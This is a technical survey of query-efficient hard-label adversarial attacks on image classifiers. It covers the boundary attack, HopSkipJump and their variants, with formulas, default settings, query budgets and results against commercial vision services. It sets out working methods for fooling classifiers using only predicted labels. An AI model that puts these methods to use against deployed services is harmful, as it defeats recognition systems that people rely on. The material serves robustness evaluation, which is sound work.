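# Query-efficient hard-label attacks on neural networks: from the boundary attack through HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and Sign Flip to their successors

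## What a hard-label attack observes and how its cost is counted

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Its input is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns these numbers into a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score. Very small changes to the numbers can change the prediction. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one is an adversarial attack.

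A hard-label attack, often called a decision-based attack, is an adversarial attack that uses only predicted labels. The attacker submits an image, gets one label back, and uses it to choose the next image. Each submission is a query, and because one label carries so little information, the early methods needed a great many queries. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) tested the boundary attack, the 2017 random-walk method from which this line of research descends, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, they report averages of 123,407 to 260,797 queries per photograph. Much of the later work has tried to achieve an equally small change to the image with fewer queries.

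### Levels of access

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) distinguish three levels of access in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole network and can compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which a score changes with each input number. In the score-based setting, the attacker sees only the output scores, but can still see small changes in a score as the image changes. In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the label with the highest score.

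How often real services fit this last description is less clear than the attack papers suggest. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often reveal only the final decision. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, think most commercial interfaces return scores for a few top labels, and cite Google's Cloud Vision. An attacker can still run a hard-label attack on any of these services by ignoring the scores, and may not lose much by doing so. In tests by Suya and colleagues, a hard-label attack mostly beat two attacks that were given the top label's confidence.

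The attacker's aim also has to be fixed before counting queries. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks one label chosen in advance. For the targeted problem, *GuidedRay* (2026) gives the attacker a correctly classified image, a target label, a limit ε on the size of the change, a budget of Q queries, and at least one image that the model already assigns to the target label. This last image is the starting point and can look nothing like the original. Some methods add a surrogate model, a network that the attacker has full access to and uses to guess useful directions. Computation on the surrogate does not count as queries.

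### The success indicator

Write x for the original image and x' for a changed one. Chen and colleagues define a success indicator φ(x'), equal to +1 if the label of x' has changed in the way the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. (Xu and colleagues use 1 and 0, which carries the same information.) One query gives one value of φ. The attacker's problem is then

minimise the distance between x' and x, subject to φ(x') = +1.

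The usual way to solve a problem like this is to follow a slope, but φ has no usable slope. Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 0.70 and "bus" a score of 0.20, a gap of 0.50. If a small change to the image cuts the gap to 0.49, an attacker who can see scores knows the change was a good one. A hard-label attacker sees "cat" both times, so φ is −1 both times and the measured difference is zero. This happens almost everywhere, because φ is flat on either side of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. At the boundary itself, φ jumps and has no derivative. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about the loss functions of white-box attacks, which become step functions once labels replace scores.

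A small change yields information only when it might flip the label, so the attacker has to work close to the boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes how attacks without a surrogate do this. The attacker first tries random noise or another picture to find an image with φ = +1, however distorted. The attacker then starts from the nearby boundary, refining the direction and shrinking the change one label at a time.

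### Measuring the change

Two definitions of distance are standard. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each entry. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single entry. For example, changing the pixels of a three-pixel grey image by 0.03, 0 and −0.04 gives an ℓ2 distortion of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.04. Changing all three by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distortion of about 0.052 and an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.03. The first change is smaller in ℓ2 and the second is smaller in ℓ∞, so "the smallest change" is meaningful only for a stated norm.

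The meaning of an ℓ2 distortion also depends on the size of the image. Dividing the distortion by the square root of the number of entries gives the typical change per entry. For a distortion of 1, this is about 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file if the image is 32×32 and in colour (3,072 entries), but about two-thirds of a step if it is 224×224 (150,528 entries). Xu and colleagues allow for this by setting their success threshold at √(0.001·d), where d is the number of entries. The threshold is 1.75 for the small image and 12.3 for the large one, which is about 8 brightness steps per entry in both cases.

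### Binary search

Given the original image and any image with φ = +1, a boundary point lies somewhere on the line between them. Binary search finds one:

1. Query the midpoint of the line.
2. If φ = +1 there, make the midpoint the new far end. If φ = −1, make it the new near end.
3. Repeat until the interval is shorter than a chosen precision θ, measured as a fraction of the original line, and return the far end, which still has the changed label.

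Each query halves the interval, so the search takes about log2(1/θ) queries. A precision of one part in a thousand takes ten queries, and doubling the precision adds only one. Chen and colleagues set θ to d^(−3/2) for ℓ2 attacks, where d is the number of entries in the image, so a search takes 18 queries on a 3,072-entry image and 26 on one with 49 times as many entries.

A line can cross the boundary several times, and the search returns one crossing without checking whether another lies closer to the original input. It also gives no information about other lines, and choosing a better line takes most of the queries.

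### Estimating a slope without a gradient

The general technique for that choice is zeroth-order estimation, which estimates the slope of a function g from its values at random nearby points. At a point z, the attack draws a random direction u, takes a small step β along it, and computes (g(z + βu) − g(z)) / β, which approximates the slope in that direction. It multiplies u by this number, repeats the process for more random directions, and averages the results. The average points roughly uphill, so a minimiser steps the other way. Cheng and colleagues found the estimate from one direction very noisy, so they averaged over 20 directions.

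With g = φ, the differences would nearly always be zero. There are two ways to avoid this. Chen and colleagues place z on the boundary, where random steps land on both sides and the labels differ. Cheng and colleagues replace φ with a quantity that varies smoothly, the distance from the original image to the boundary along a given direction. An attacker can measure that distance using labels, but each measurement takes a binary search.

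Both routes get harder as images grow. In a space of d dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, and the squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/d. Xu and colleagues derive what happens when the attacker tries q random, mutually perpendicular directions and learns only the sign of the slope along each. The squared cosine between the resulting estimate and the true gradient then averages

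(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1).

For q = 100 and d = 3,072 this is 0.021, which gives a typical cosine of 0.14 and an angle of about 82 degrees. An estimate this rough is still enough to make progress over many steps. For d = 150,528 the typical cosine falls to 0.021 and the angle is nearly 89 degrees. Matching the small image's accuracy on the large one would take about 4,900 directions instead of 100. The formula assumes that every sign is right.

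The table applies both formulas to the image sizes common in this literature. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs.

| Data set | Image size | Entries (d) | Classes | Queries per binary search, θ = d^(−3/2) | Typical cosine from 100 signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 15 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10, 100 | 18 | 0.14 |
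| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 26 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet, for some networks | 299×299, colour | 268,203 | 1,000 | 28 | 0.015 |

Experiments roughly agree with this. Chen and colleagues found that their attack converged quickly on MNIST but was still improving after 25,000 queries on ImageNet. They conjecture that the number of queries an attack needs depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary. Attackers can't change the boundary, but they can reduce the dimension they search in. Several later methods draw random perturbations in a smaller space, such as 56×56 pixels with three colour channels (9,408 entries), and enlarge them to image size. This works to the extent that the smaller space can still represent the useful directions.

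### Counting queries and reporting results

Every label obtained from the model under test counts as a query, whether it is used to find a starting image, run a binary search, estimate a gradient or check that a step was not too long. Chen and colleagues give practical reasons to keep the total low: services limit the rate of requests, charge for each one, and may treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote, so an attack that used all 25,000 queries in their budget would have needed about 14 minutes for one image. Suya and colleagues mention a case without such limits, in which the attacker has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware and can query it as often as they like.

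Papers report an attack's results in one of two ways. The first fixes a query budget and gives the mean or median distortion over a set of test images. The second fixes a query budget and a distortion threshold, and gives the success rate, the share of images whose distortion falls below the threshold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines robustness in two corresponding ways, as the average distance to the nearest adversarial example and as the model's worst-case performance within a fixed distance. The success rate converts directly into accuracy under attack. If a model classifies 95% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on 60% of those, the model's accuracy under attack is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%.

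The two measures can disagree about which attack is better. Suppose attacks A and B each spend 5,000 queries on the same five images and end with these invented ℓ2 distortions:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean | Median | Success rate at threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.76 | 1.0 | 60% |
| Attack B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.12 | 1.7 | 80% |

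Attack A has the lower mean and median distortion, but Attack B has the higher success rate because four of its images fall just under the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1.2 reduces B's success rate to zero and leaves A's at 60%. In published tables, too, the best attack can depend on the metric, though the margins are usually small. For example, at 4,000 queries against CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, Xu and colleagues' method has the lower mean distortion (12.25 against 12.66), while a rival has the higher success rate (65.6% against 65.1%).

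Distortions from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same norm. Cheng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report means, which a few hard-to-attack images can raise. Chen and colleagues report medians. Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of entries, so halving the distortion cuts their score to a quarter. Query budgets also differ. The counts in 2018 ran to six figures, while Xu and colleagues stop at 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones.

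Whatever the measure, the distortion an attack finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because a better attack, or the same attack with more queries, might find a closer one.

### Why evaluators use label-only attacks

A tester with full access to a model can use its gradients, and this white-box attack is normally the stronger test, but it fails when the gradients are missing or misleading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients an attacker could not use. With adapted attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. This effect, called gradient masking, does not remove the adversarial examples. They list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign, because this should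 not happen if the gradients are sound.

Masking can also be accidental. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of heavily quantised networks, which round their numbers to a few levels to save memory. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Decision trees have no gradient at all, but Cheng and colleagues still found small adversarial changes for tree models within about 30,000 queries. A label-only attack applies to all of these without modification.

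A failed attack is much weaker evidence. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump succeeded in 18.7% of cases against a new defence, while gradient-based attacks succeeded in 31.2% to 37.2%. It treats this as a sign that the defence does not depend on gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks should do better when gradients are not masked, but the HopSkipJump runs stopped at 3,000 queries, and an attack that ran out of queries would produce the same ordering. Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing attacks at their default settings is not a sufficient test of a new defence. To rule out masking this way, a tester would at least need to show that the success rate had stopped rising as the query limit increased.

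## The boundary attack: a random walk that keeps only successes

The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label is still wrong. Most earlier attacks started from the original and altered it until the label changed. Brendel and colleagues presented the boundary attack in 2017 as the first label-only attack to work on deep networks and natural photographs. Nearly a decade later, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes it as pioneering but extremely inefficient, because it searches blindly.

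### One iteration of the walk

Let z be the current image and r its ℓ2 distance from the original, x. The attack runs as follows:

1. Find a starting image. For an untargeted attack, set every pixel at random and redraw until the model gives a wrong label. For a targeted attack, take any image that the model assigns to the target label.
2. Draw a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for every entry of the image, and scale this noise to length δ·r.
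3. Add the noise to z and project the result onto the sphere of radius r around x. The image has now moved sideways, without getting closer to x or further away. Query the model.
4. If the label is still wrong, move towards x by ε·r and query again.
5. If the label is wrong here too, this image becomes the new z. After a failure in step 3 or step 4, z stays where it was. Return to step 2.

The attack also clips pixel values to the valid range. With r = 40 and both δ and ε at 0.01, the sideways move has length 0.4 and a success reduces the distance to 39.6. Guo, Frank and Weinberger count two queries per iteration, one after each move, in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018). Since z always has a wrong label, a tester can stop at any time and still have an adversarial example.

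The walk needs only a yes or no after each query, so a tester can define success however they like. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) attacked Google's Cloud Vision service with a photograph of a person. They counted an image as a success if the top label contained the word "bear" and no label mentioned a face or a person. After 346 queries, the attack had produced such an image, though the change to the photograph was still visible.

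### How the step sizes adjust

The only two settings that matter much are the length of the sideways move, δ, and the length of the inward move, ε. The attack adjusts both as it runs.

The attack adjusts δ according to how often the sideways move alone leaves the label wrong. If z lies on the decision boundary and the boundary is flat nearby, about half of the sideways moves should succeed, because each direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite and only one of the two leads to the wrong-label side. A success rate well below half means that the moves are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, so the attack reduces δ. If the rate is near half or higher, the attack increases δ.

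The attack adjusts ε, the size of the inward move, by tracking how often that move succeeds after a successful sideways move. It increases ε when the inward move succeeds often and decreases it when the move usually fails. Brendel and colleagues consider the attack converged when ε has shrunk to zero.

A rough calculation shows how small ε has to be. Let the boundary be flat, and let α be the angle between the line from x to z and the perpendicular to the boundary. A typical sideways move in a good direction carries the image about δ·r·sin α/√d past the boundary, where d is the number of entries. The sphere curves back towards x, which costs about (δ²/2)·r·cos α of that clearance, and the inward move costs another ε·r·cos α. The label stays wrong only if

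ε < δ·tan α/√d − δ²/2.

The right-hand side is largest when δ = tan α/√d, where it equals tan²α/(2d). For a 224×224 colour photograph and an angle of 45 degrees, this is about 3.3 millionths, so bringing the image 1% closer takes about 3,000 accepted steps. On a 32×32 colour image it takes about 60. Early in the walk, z is far from the nearest boundary point and α is close to a right angle. At 85 degrees, the same 1% takes only about 23 accepted steps on the larger photograph. Progress is therefore quick at first and very slow near the end, which fits Brendel and colleagues' observation that ε usually has to shrink as the image approaches the original.

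Foolbox, the Python library that hosts the reference implementation, starts both step sizes at 0.01, multiplies or divides them by 1.5 when adjusting, and stops once ε falls below 1e-07 or after 25,000 steps. That limit applies to steps, not queries. According to the library's documentation, images attacked in the same batch can influence each other slightly. An older version, described in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, ran 5,000 iterations with up to 25 trials in each, so the budget of the "default" boundary attack depends on the version.

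### Distortion and query counts

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three white-box attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and steps to the nearest class boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a long gradient-based optimisation. The comparison used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet, where the attacks were run on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. The table gives the median squared ℓ2 distance per entry for untargeted attacks, where lower is better.

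| Model attacked | Boundary attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 3.6e-03 | 2.2e-03 | 4.3e-03 | 4.2e-02 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 5.6e-06 | 7.5e-06 | 5.8e-06 | 2.5e-05 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 2.9e-07 | 5.7e-07 | 1.9e-07 | 1.0e-06 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 1.0e-07 | 2.2e-07 | 7.5e-08 | 1.0e-06 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 6.5e-08 | 7.6e-08 | 5.2e-08 | 9.7e-07 |

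The boundary attack ranks first on CIFAR-10 and second everywhere else, which is impressive for a method that uses only labels. On ResNet-50, Carlini-Wagner's distortion is about 1.5 times as large as the boundary attack's (scores of 2.2e-07 and 1.0e-07). This may overstate the boundary attack's advantage, because Carlini-Wagner ran at its default settings. It also did worse than the much simpler DeepFool on all three ImageNet networks, which suggests that the defaults did not suit them. In the targeted tests, Carlini-Wagner found smaller changes than the boundary attack on all three models, scoring 5.7e-06 against 9.9e-06 on VGG-19.

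These distances are also very small. Even with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 1.0e-07 means a typical change of 0.0003 per entry, less than a tenth of one brightness step. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would round away most of that change, so the scores apply to a model that accepts fractional pixel values.

Over 20 images on ResNet-50, the boundary attack averaged 1.2 million queries, each a forward pass through the model. DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, which compute gradients, and Carlini-Wagner needed about 16,000 of each. Brendel and colleagues point out that the change to an image becomes almost invisible long before the walk converges. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only the cat, but the model still classified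 the image as a Dalmatian.

Cheng and colleagues also measured this slow finish. Their run of the boundary attack on ResNet-50 reached an average ℓ2 distortion of 5.98 after about 123,000 queries and 3.77 after about 261,000. More than doubling the queries cut the distortion by only 37% and left it at nearly twice the 1.94 that the Carlini-Wagner attack reached. The distortions that match those of white-box attacks come from walks run to convergence, so a tester with a few thousand queries shouldn't expect them.

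The boundary attack did well on models with masked gradients. Brendel and colleagues tested it on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened scores of a first and leaves the attacker with gradients near zero. FGSM failed outright. The boundary attack's score rose from 3.6e-03 to 4.2e-03 on MNIST and from 5.6e-06 to 1.3e-05 on CIFAR-10. They call these perturbations fairly similar to those for undefended networks. That is a little generous for CIFAR-10, where the distance grew by about half, but the perturbations are still tiny and the defence clearly did not stop the attack.

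They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, which were harder to attack. A few images reached scores near 1e-07, but most ended between 1e-03 and 1e-02, a typical change of roughly 8 to 25 brightness steps per entry. Some images had noticeable noise.

### What a rejected step throws away

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the attack's inefficiency to rejected steps. If about half the sideways moves succeed, each of the others uses a query and leaves z unchanged. Failed inward moves waste queries too.

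A failed sideways move still carries information. Near a flat boundary, if adding some noise restores the correct label, subtracting the same noise would probably have kept the label wrong. The boundary attack discards this information and draws its next direction from scratch. An accepted step changes z but doesn't affect which directions the attack tries next. Apart from z, the attack keeps only the success rate, which it uses to set δ and ε. HopSkipJump later used the labels from both failed and successful trials to estimate a direction. Brendel and colleagues had suggested making the random draws depend on recent successes and failures, or learning a better distribution for a given model.

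### Drawing better noise

Brunner and colleagues kept the boundary attack's random walk but changed how it samples noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours. They reasoned that an attacker should use knowledge about images to sample directions that are more likely to succeed more often, and tried three ways of doing so.

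The first replaces Gaussian noise with Perlin noise, a random pattern from computer graphics with low spatial frequency, meaning that its values change gradually across the image. The second multiplies the noise by a mask, the absolute difference between z and x at each pixel, so the attack concentrates its changes where the two images still differ.

The third uses a surrogate model. The attack moves a short way from z towards x, computes the surrogate's gradient there, and removes the part that points along the line to x. It then mixes the rest with the random noise:

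direction = (1 − w)·noise + w·surrogate gradient,

where both parts have length 1. The weight w reflects how far the tester trusts the surrogate, and values up to 0.5 generally worked well. Because the random part remains, a poor surrogate normally slows the attack down instead of stopping it. With a high w and a surrogate whose gradients are irrelevant to the target model, the attack would do worse than with no surrogate.

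Brunner and colleagues tested every combination against an Inception-v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target label. They counted an attack as successful if its ℓ2 distortion was below 25.89, equivalent to changing every color value in a 299×299 image by about 13 brightness steps.

| Added to the walk | Success at 5,000 queries | At 10,000 | At 15,000 | Median queries to success |
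|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 25% | 33% | Not reached |
| Surrogate | 19% | 29% | 38% | Not reached |
| Mask | 22% | 35% | 44% | Not reached |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 47% | 57% | 10,826 |
| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 72% | 80% | 5,485 |
| All three | 48% | 69% | 85% | 5,432 |

Most of the gain came without a surrogate. Adding one to the other two changes barely moved the median and slightly lowered the success rate at 10,000 queries. This surrogate was so weak that attacking it directly and submitting the results to the target model worked for only 9% of images. Better surrogates helped much more in a 2018 competition on 64×64 images with 1,000 queries each, where Brunner and colleagues took second place in the targeted track. Perlin noise reduced their median distortion from 20.2 to 15.1, and a pair of surrogates, one of them trained to resist attacks, reduced it further to 9.5.

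The ImageNet figures also depend on a good starting image. For each image, the attack started from the closest picture of the target class in the validation set. An attacker without such a collection would start further away, and the mask would have fewer matching areas to protect.

They also dropped the original step-size rule, because within 15,000 queries the success statistics were too noisy to be useful. They set δ to 0.05 and ε to 0.002, shrank both as consecutive failures accumulated, and restored them after a success or after 50 failures in a row. Beyond about 10,000 queries, this schedule wasted queries because the restored steps were too long. Their unmodified walk performed better than in earlier papers, which they attribute to these settings or to the starting images.

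Guo and colleagues independently arrived at low-frequency noise, which they build from only the slowest-varying waves in each image direction. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction reduces the search from 150,528 dimensions to 2,352, and their attack chooses the fraction separately for each image. On ResNet-50, the median number of queries to reach an ℓ2 distortion of 12.27 in successful untargeted runs fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Part of this saving came from fixing δ at 0.2, which removed the need to query after the sideways move and halved the number of queries per iteration. The median number of iterations fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8.

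The smaller search space only partly explains the rest. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricted perturbations to different frequency bands and found that the benefit came from using low frequencies, not from reducing the number of dimensions in general. This matters, for example, against defences that filter out fine noise. When Guo and colleagues put JPEG compression in front of the model, the ordinary boundary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries, so a test using only that attack would have made the defence look effective. The low-frequency version, however, brought the average distortion down to about the success threshold.

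### Convergence and choice of norm

Even with better noise, the walk has no convergence guarantee, and Cheng and colleagues list this among its main weaknesses. When ε reaches zero, random steps no longer help, but a closer boundary point may exist elsewhere. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image, and it settled on two different solutions. The two were at similar distances from the original, which is reassuring, but the test covered only one image.

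The boundary attack is also specific to the ℓ2 norm, as Chen and colleagues note. The sphere in step 3 is a set of points at equal ℓ2 distance, and nothing in the procedure limits the largest change to a single entry. In their untargeted tests on ImageNet, the attack had a median ℓ2 distortion of 2.71 after 20,000 queries. A distortion of that size, spread evenly, would change every entry by 0.007, but the median ℓ∞ distortion was 0.030, about four times as much. The walk therefore minimises the wrong quantity when a model is claimed to be robust in ℓ∞, and its result can substantially overstate the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example.

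## HopSkipJump: using every label to estimate a direction

HopSkipJump queries the model at many random points around one boundary point and combines all the labels into an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Failed queries, which the boundary attack discards, count as much as successful ones in this estimate. Chen and colleagues released the attack in 2019 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020. It was previously called Boundary Attack++, according to a copy of the code's documentation on ecosyste.ms.

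In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) trace the idea to earlier research on digital watermarks, hidden marks in images that a detector reports as present or absent. From 1997 onwards, attackers removed such marks by finding boundary points with binary search and estimating the gradient there. Maho and colleagues consider HopSkipJump very similar to one of these methods, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack.

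### One iteration

For an untargeted attack, the starting image is a blend of the original, x, with random noise, and the attack increases the share of noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, it is any picture from the target class. (One passage of the paper has these two the wrong way round.) Iteration t then runs as follows:

1. Run a binary search on the line between the current image and x, to precision θ. Call the resulting boundary point z and its distance from x r.
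2. Draw B = 100√t random directions u, each of length 1, and query z + δu for each of them, where δ is a very small length.
3. Compute the normal estimate, (1/B) Σ φ(z + δu)·u, and scale it to length 1. Call the result v.
4. Set the step length ξ to r/√t and query z + ξv. If φ = −1, halve ξ and query again, until φ = +1.
5. Use z + ξv as the current image in iteration t + 1.

After the last iteration, one more binary search returns the image to the boundary.

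Step 4 usually moves the image further from x, but if the direction is good, the next binary search brings it closer to x than it was before the step. Suppose the boundary is flat, its nearest point is 5 units from x, and z lies on it at distance 10. A step of length 10 along the exact normal moves the image to a distance of 17.3. The line from there back to x crosses the boundary at a distance of 5.8, so one iteration removes most of the avoidable distortion.

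### Why the average points along the normal

Each random direction u has a part along the normal and a part perpendicular to it. If the boundary is flat and z lies on it, φ is +1 when u points towards the changed-label side and −1 when it points away. Multiplying each u by φ therefore makes every direction point towards the changed-label side. When the results are summed, the parts along the normal add up, and the perpendicular parts tend to cancel because their directions are random.

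For example, suppose an image has only two pixels and the boundary's normal points along the first. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives φ = +1 and contributes (0.6, 0.8). The direction (−0.8, 0.6) gives φ = −1, so that query failed, but it contributes (0.8, −0.6) and counts equally in the average. The average is (0.7, 0.1), which is about 8 degrees from the normal.

The cancellation is much slower in a large image. With 3,072 entries, the part of a random unit vector along the normal has an average size of only 0.014, while the sideways remainder in an average of 100 vectors has a length of about 0.1. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive the expected cosine between the estimate and the true normal. For a model that always gives the same answer, and a point exactly on the boundary, their formula reduces to

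1/√(1 + π(d − 1)/(2B)).

With B = 100, the cosine is about 0.14 for a 32×32 colour image, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' formula. As long as the cosine is small, doubling it takes four times as many queries.

When the estimated direction is rough, long steps help early, while the attack is far from the best boundary point, and do harm near the end. In the example above, a direction with a cosine of 0.14 and a step of 10 would increase the distance from 10 to 11.4, while a step of 2 would reduce it to 9.8. But if the nearest boundary point were only 0.5 units from x instead of 5, the same direction and a step of 10 would reduce the distance from 10 to 3.7. This is a good reason to shrink the step as t grows. The published algorithm checks only that the label has changed, not that the distance has fallen. Distortion can therefore rise from one iteration to the next, so a tester should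 store the closest image found so far.

### The ℓ∞ version

To minimise the largest change to any entry of the image, Chen and colleagues replace each entry of the estimated normal vector with its sign, so every entry of the image moves up or down by the same amount. The initial step length is still r/√t, but r is now the ℓ∞ distance.

Second, they replace the straight line in the binary search with clipping. For a limit c, clipping leaves an entry alone if it is within c of the original value and otherwise moves it to the nearest value that is. If the original pixels are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the current ones are (0.9, 0.45, 0.6), clipping at c = 0.1 gives (0.6, 0.45, 0.6). The search looks for the smallest c that keeps the changed label. (The paper's formula for this operation has some symbols in the wrong places, and anyone implementing it should work from the description.)

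### Three theorems and what they assume

The theorems concern the score margin S. For an untargeted attack, S is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the original label, so φ is the sign of S and the boundary is where S = 0. At a boundary point, the gradient ∇S is perpendicular to the boundary.

The first theorem is about an idealised attack that knows the true gradient and lands exactly on the boundary after every step. It covers two-class models and assumes that S is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and that the gradient never gets close to zero on the boundary. If the step length is r·t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, the cosine of the angle between z − x and ∇S approaches 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks at least as fast as a constant times t^(q−1). When the cosine equals 1, the line from x meets the boundary at a right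 angle and no small sideways move helps. Such a stationary point need not be the nearest boundary point, so the theorem doesn't rule out a much closer adversarial example elsewhere.

HopSkipJump uses q = 1/2, which is just outside the theorem's range. The proof needs the sum of t^(−2q) to be finite, but at q = 1/2 this is the sum of 1/t, which diverges. More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover directions estimated from labels. *Sign-OPT* (2019), which introduced a rival attack, criticises HopSkipJump for lacking a convergence rate.

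The second theorem is about bias. Even with unlimited queries, a nonzero δ distorts the estimate, because the boundary may curve within the distance that the probes reach. If z is exactly on the boundary, the cosine between the expected estimate and ∇S is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²),

which tends to 1 as δ shrinks to zero. The proof divides the sphere of directions into two caps, where the label is certain to match the side that u points to, and a thin band between them, where curvature might flip it. Shrinking δ narrows the band.

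Because the bound contains a factor of d², δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d. With δ = r/d, the dimension drops out and the bound becomes 1 − (9/8)(r/R)², where R is the smallest radius of curvature that the assumptions allow. The cosine is at least 0.989 when r is a tenth of R, but the bound guarantees nothing when r is more than about 0.94 of R. The bound applies to the average over infinitely many probes and does not limit how far a batch of 100 can stray from that average.

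The third theorem deals with part of that random error. Binary search leaves z slightly on the changed-label side, so more than half of the probes return +1. If 90 out of 100 do, the plain average is mostly a sum of random directions with equal weights. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the mean label from each label before averaging:

(1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(z + δu) − mean label)·u.

With a 90–10 split, the mean label is 0.8. Subtracting it gives each +1 a weight of 0.2 and each −1 a weight of −1.8, so the rare labels, which carry more information, count for more. According to the theorem, this subtraction reduces the variance whenever the expected label differs from zero by at least on the order of 1/√B.

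A direct calculation, ignoring some very small terms, gives a new variance of (1 − m²)·B/(B − 1) times the old, where m is the expected label and B is the number of probes. With 100 probes and a 75–25 split between the labels, the variance falls by about a quarter. The formula printed in the theorem gives larger reductions, apparently because the labels are 0 and 1 in the proof but −1 and +1 in the statement.

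### Where the default settings come from

The settings for θ and δ depend on how close the binary search gets to the boundary. Let ρ be the distance from x to the image where the search begins. In the ℓ2 version, the search can leave z as far as θρ from the boundary. A random probe of length δ moves only about δ/√d along the normal, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. If this distance is much less than θρ, every probe returns the same label and the batch is wasted. Chen and colleagues therefore set δ/√d equal to θρ, so δ = √d·θρ. The bias bound requires δ to be proportional to 1/d, so they choose δ = ρ/d, which gives θ = d^(−3/2).

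In the ℓ∞ version, the search can leave an error of θρ in every entry. These errors can add up to an ℓ2 distance of √d·θρ, so δ has to be √d times longer relative to θ. Keeping δ = ρ/d then gives θ = d^(−2). The extra precision adds only 9 queries to each search on a 224×224 colour image (35 instead of 26) and 6 on a 32×32 one (24 instead of 18).

These lengths are so small that rounding becomes a problem. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 on a 224×224 image, a probe changes a typical entry by about one part in a billion, which is too little to register for most pixel values in 32-bit arithmetic. Foolbox lets the user raise the numerical precision, which its documentation describes as slower but more stable, and adjust gamma, a multiplier that scales θ.

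Chen and colleagues tested the choice of δ on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet. At iterations 10 to 60, they compared the estimate with the model's true gradient, with δ set from 0.01 to 100 times their proposed length. The proposed length gave the highest cosine similarity on average. Subtracting the mean label improved the estimate further, especially at poorly chosen lengths, where the labels were most lopsided. However, the proposed length in this experiment is ten times the one in the main text. This may be a misprint, but if both formulas are right, the results support using a longer probe than the default.

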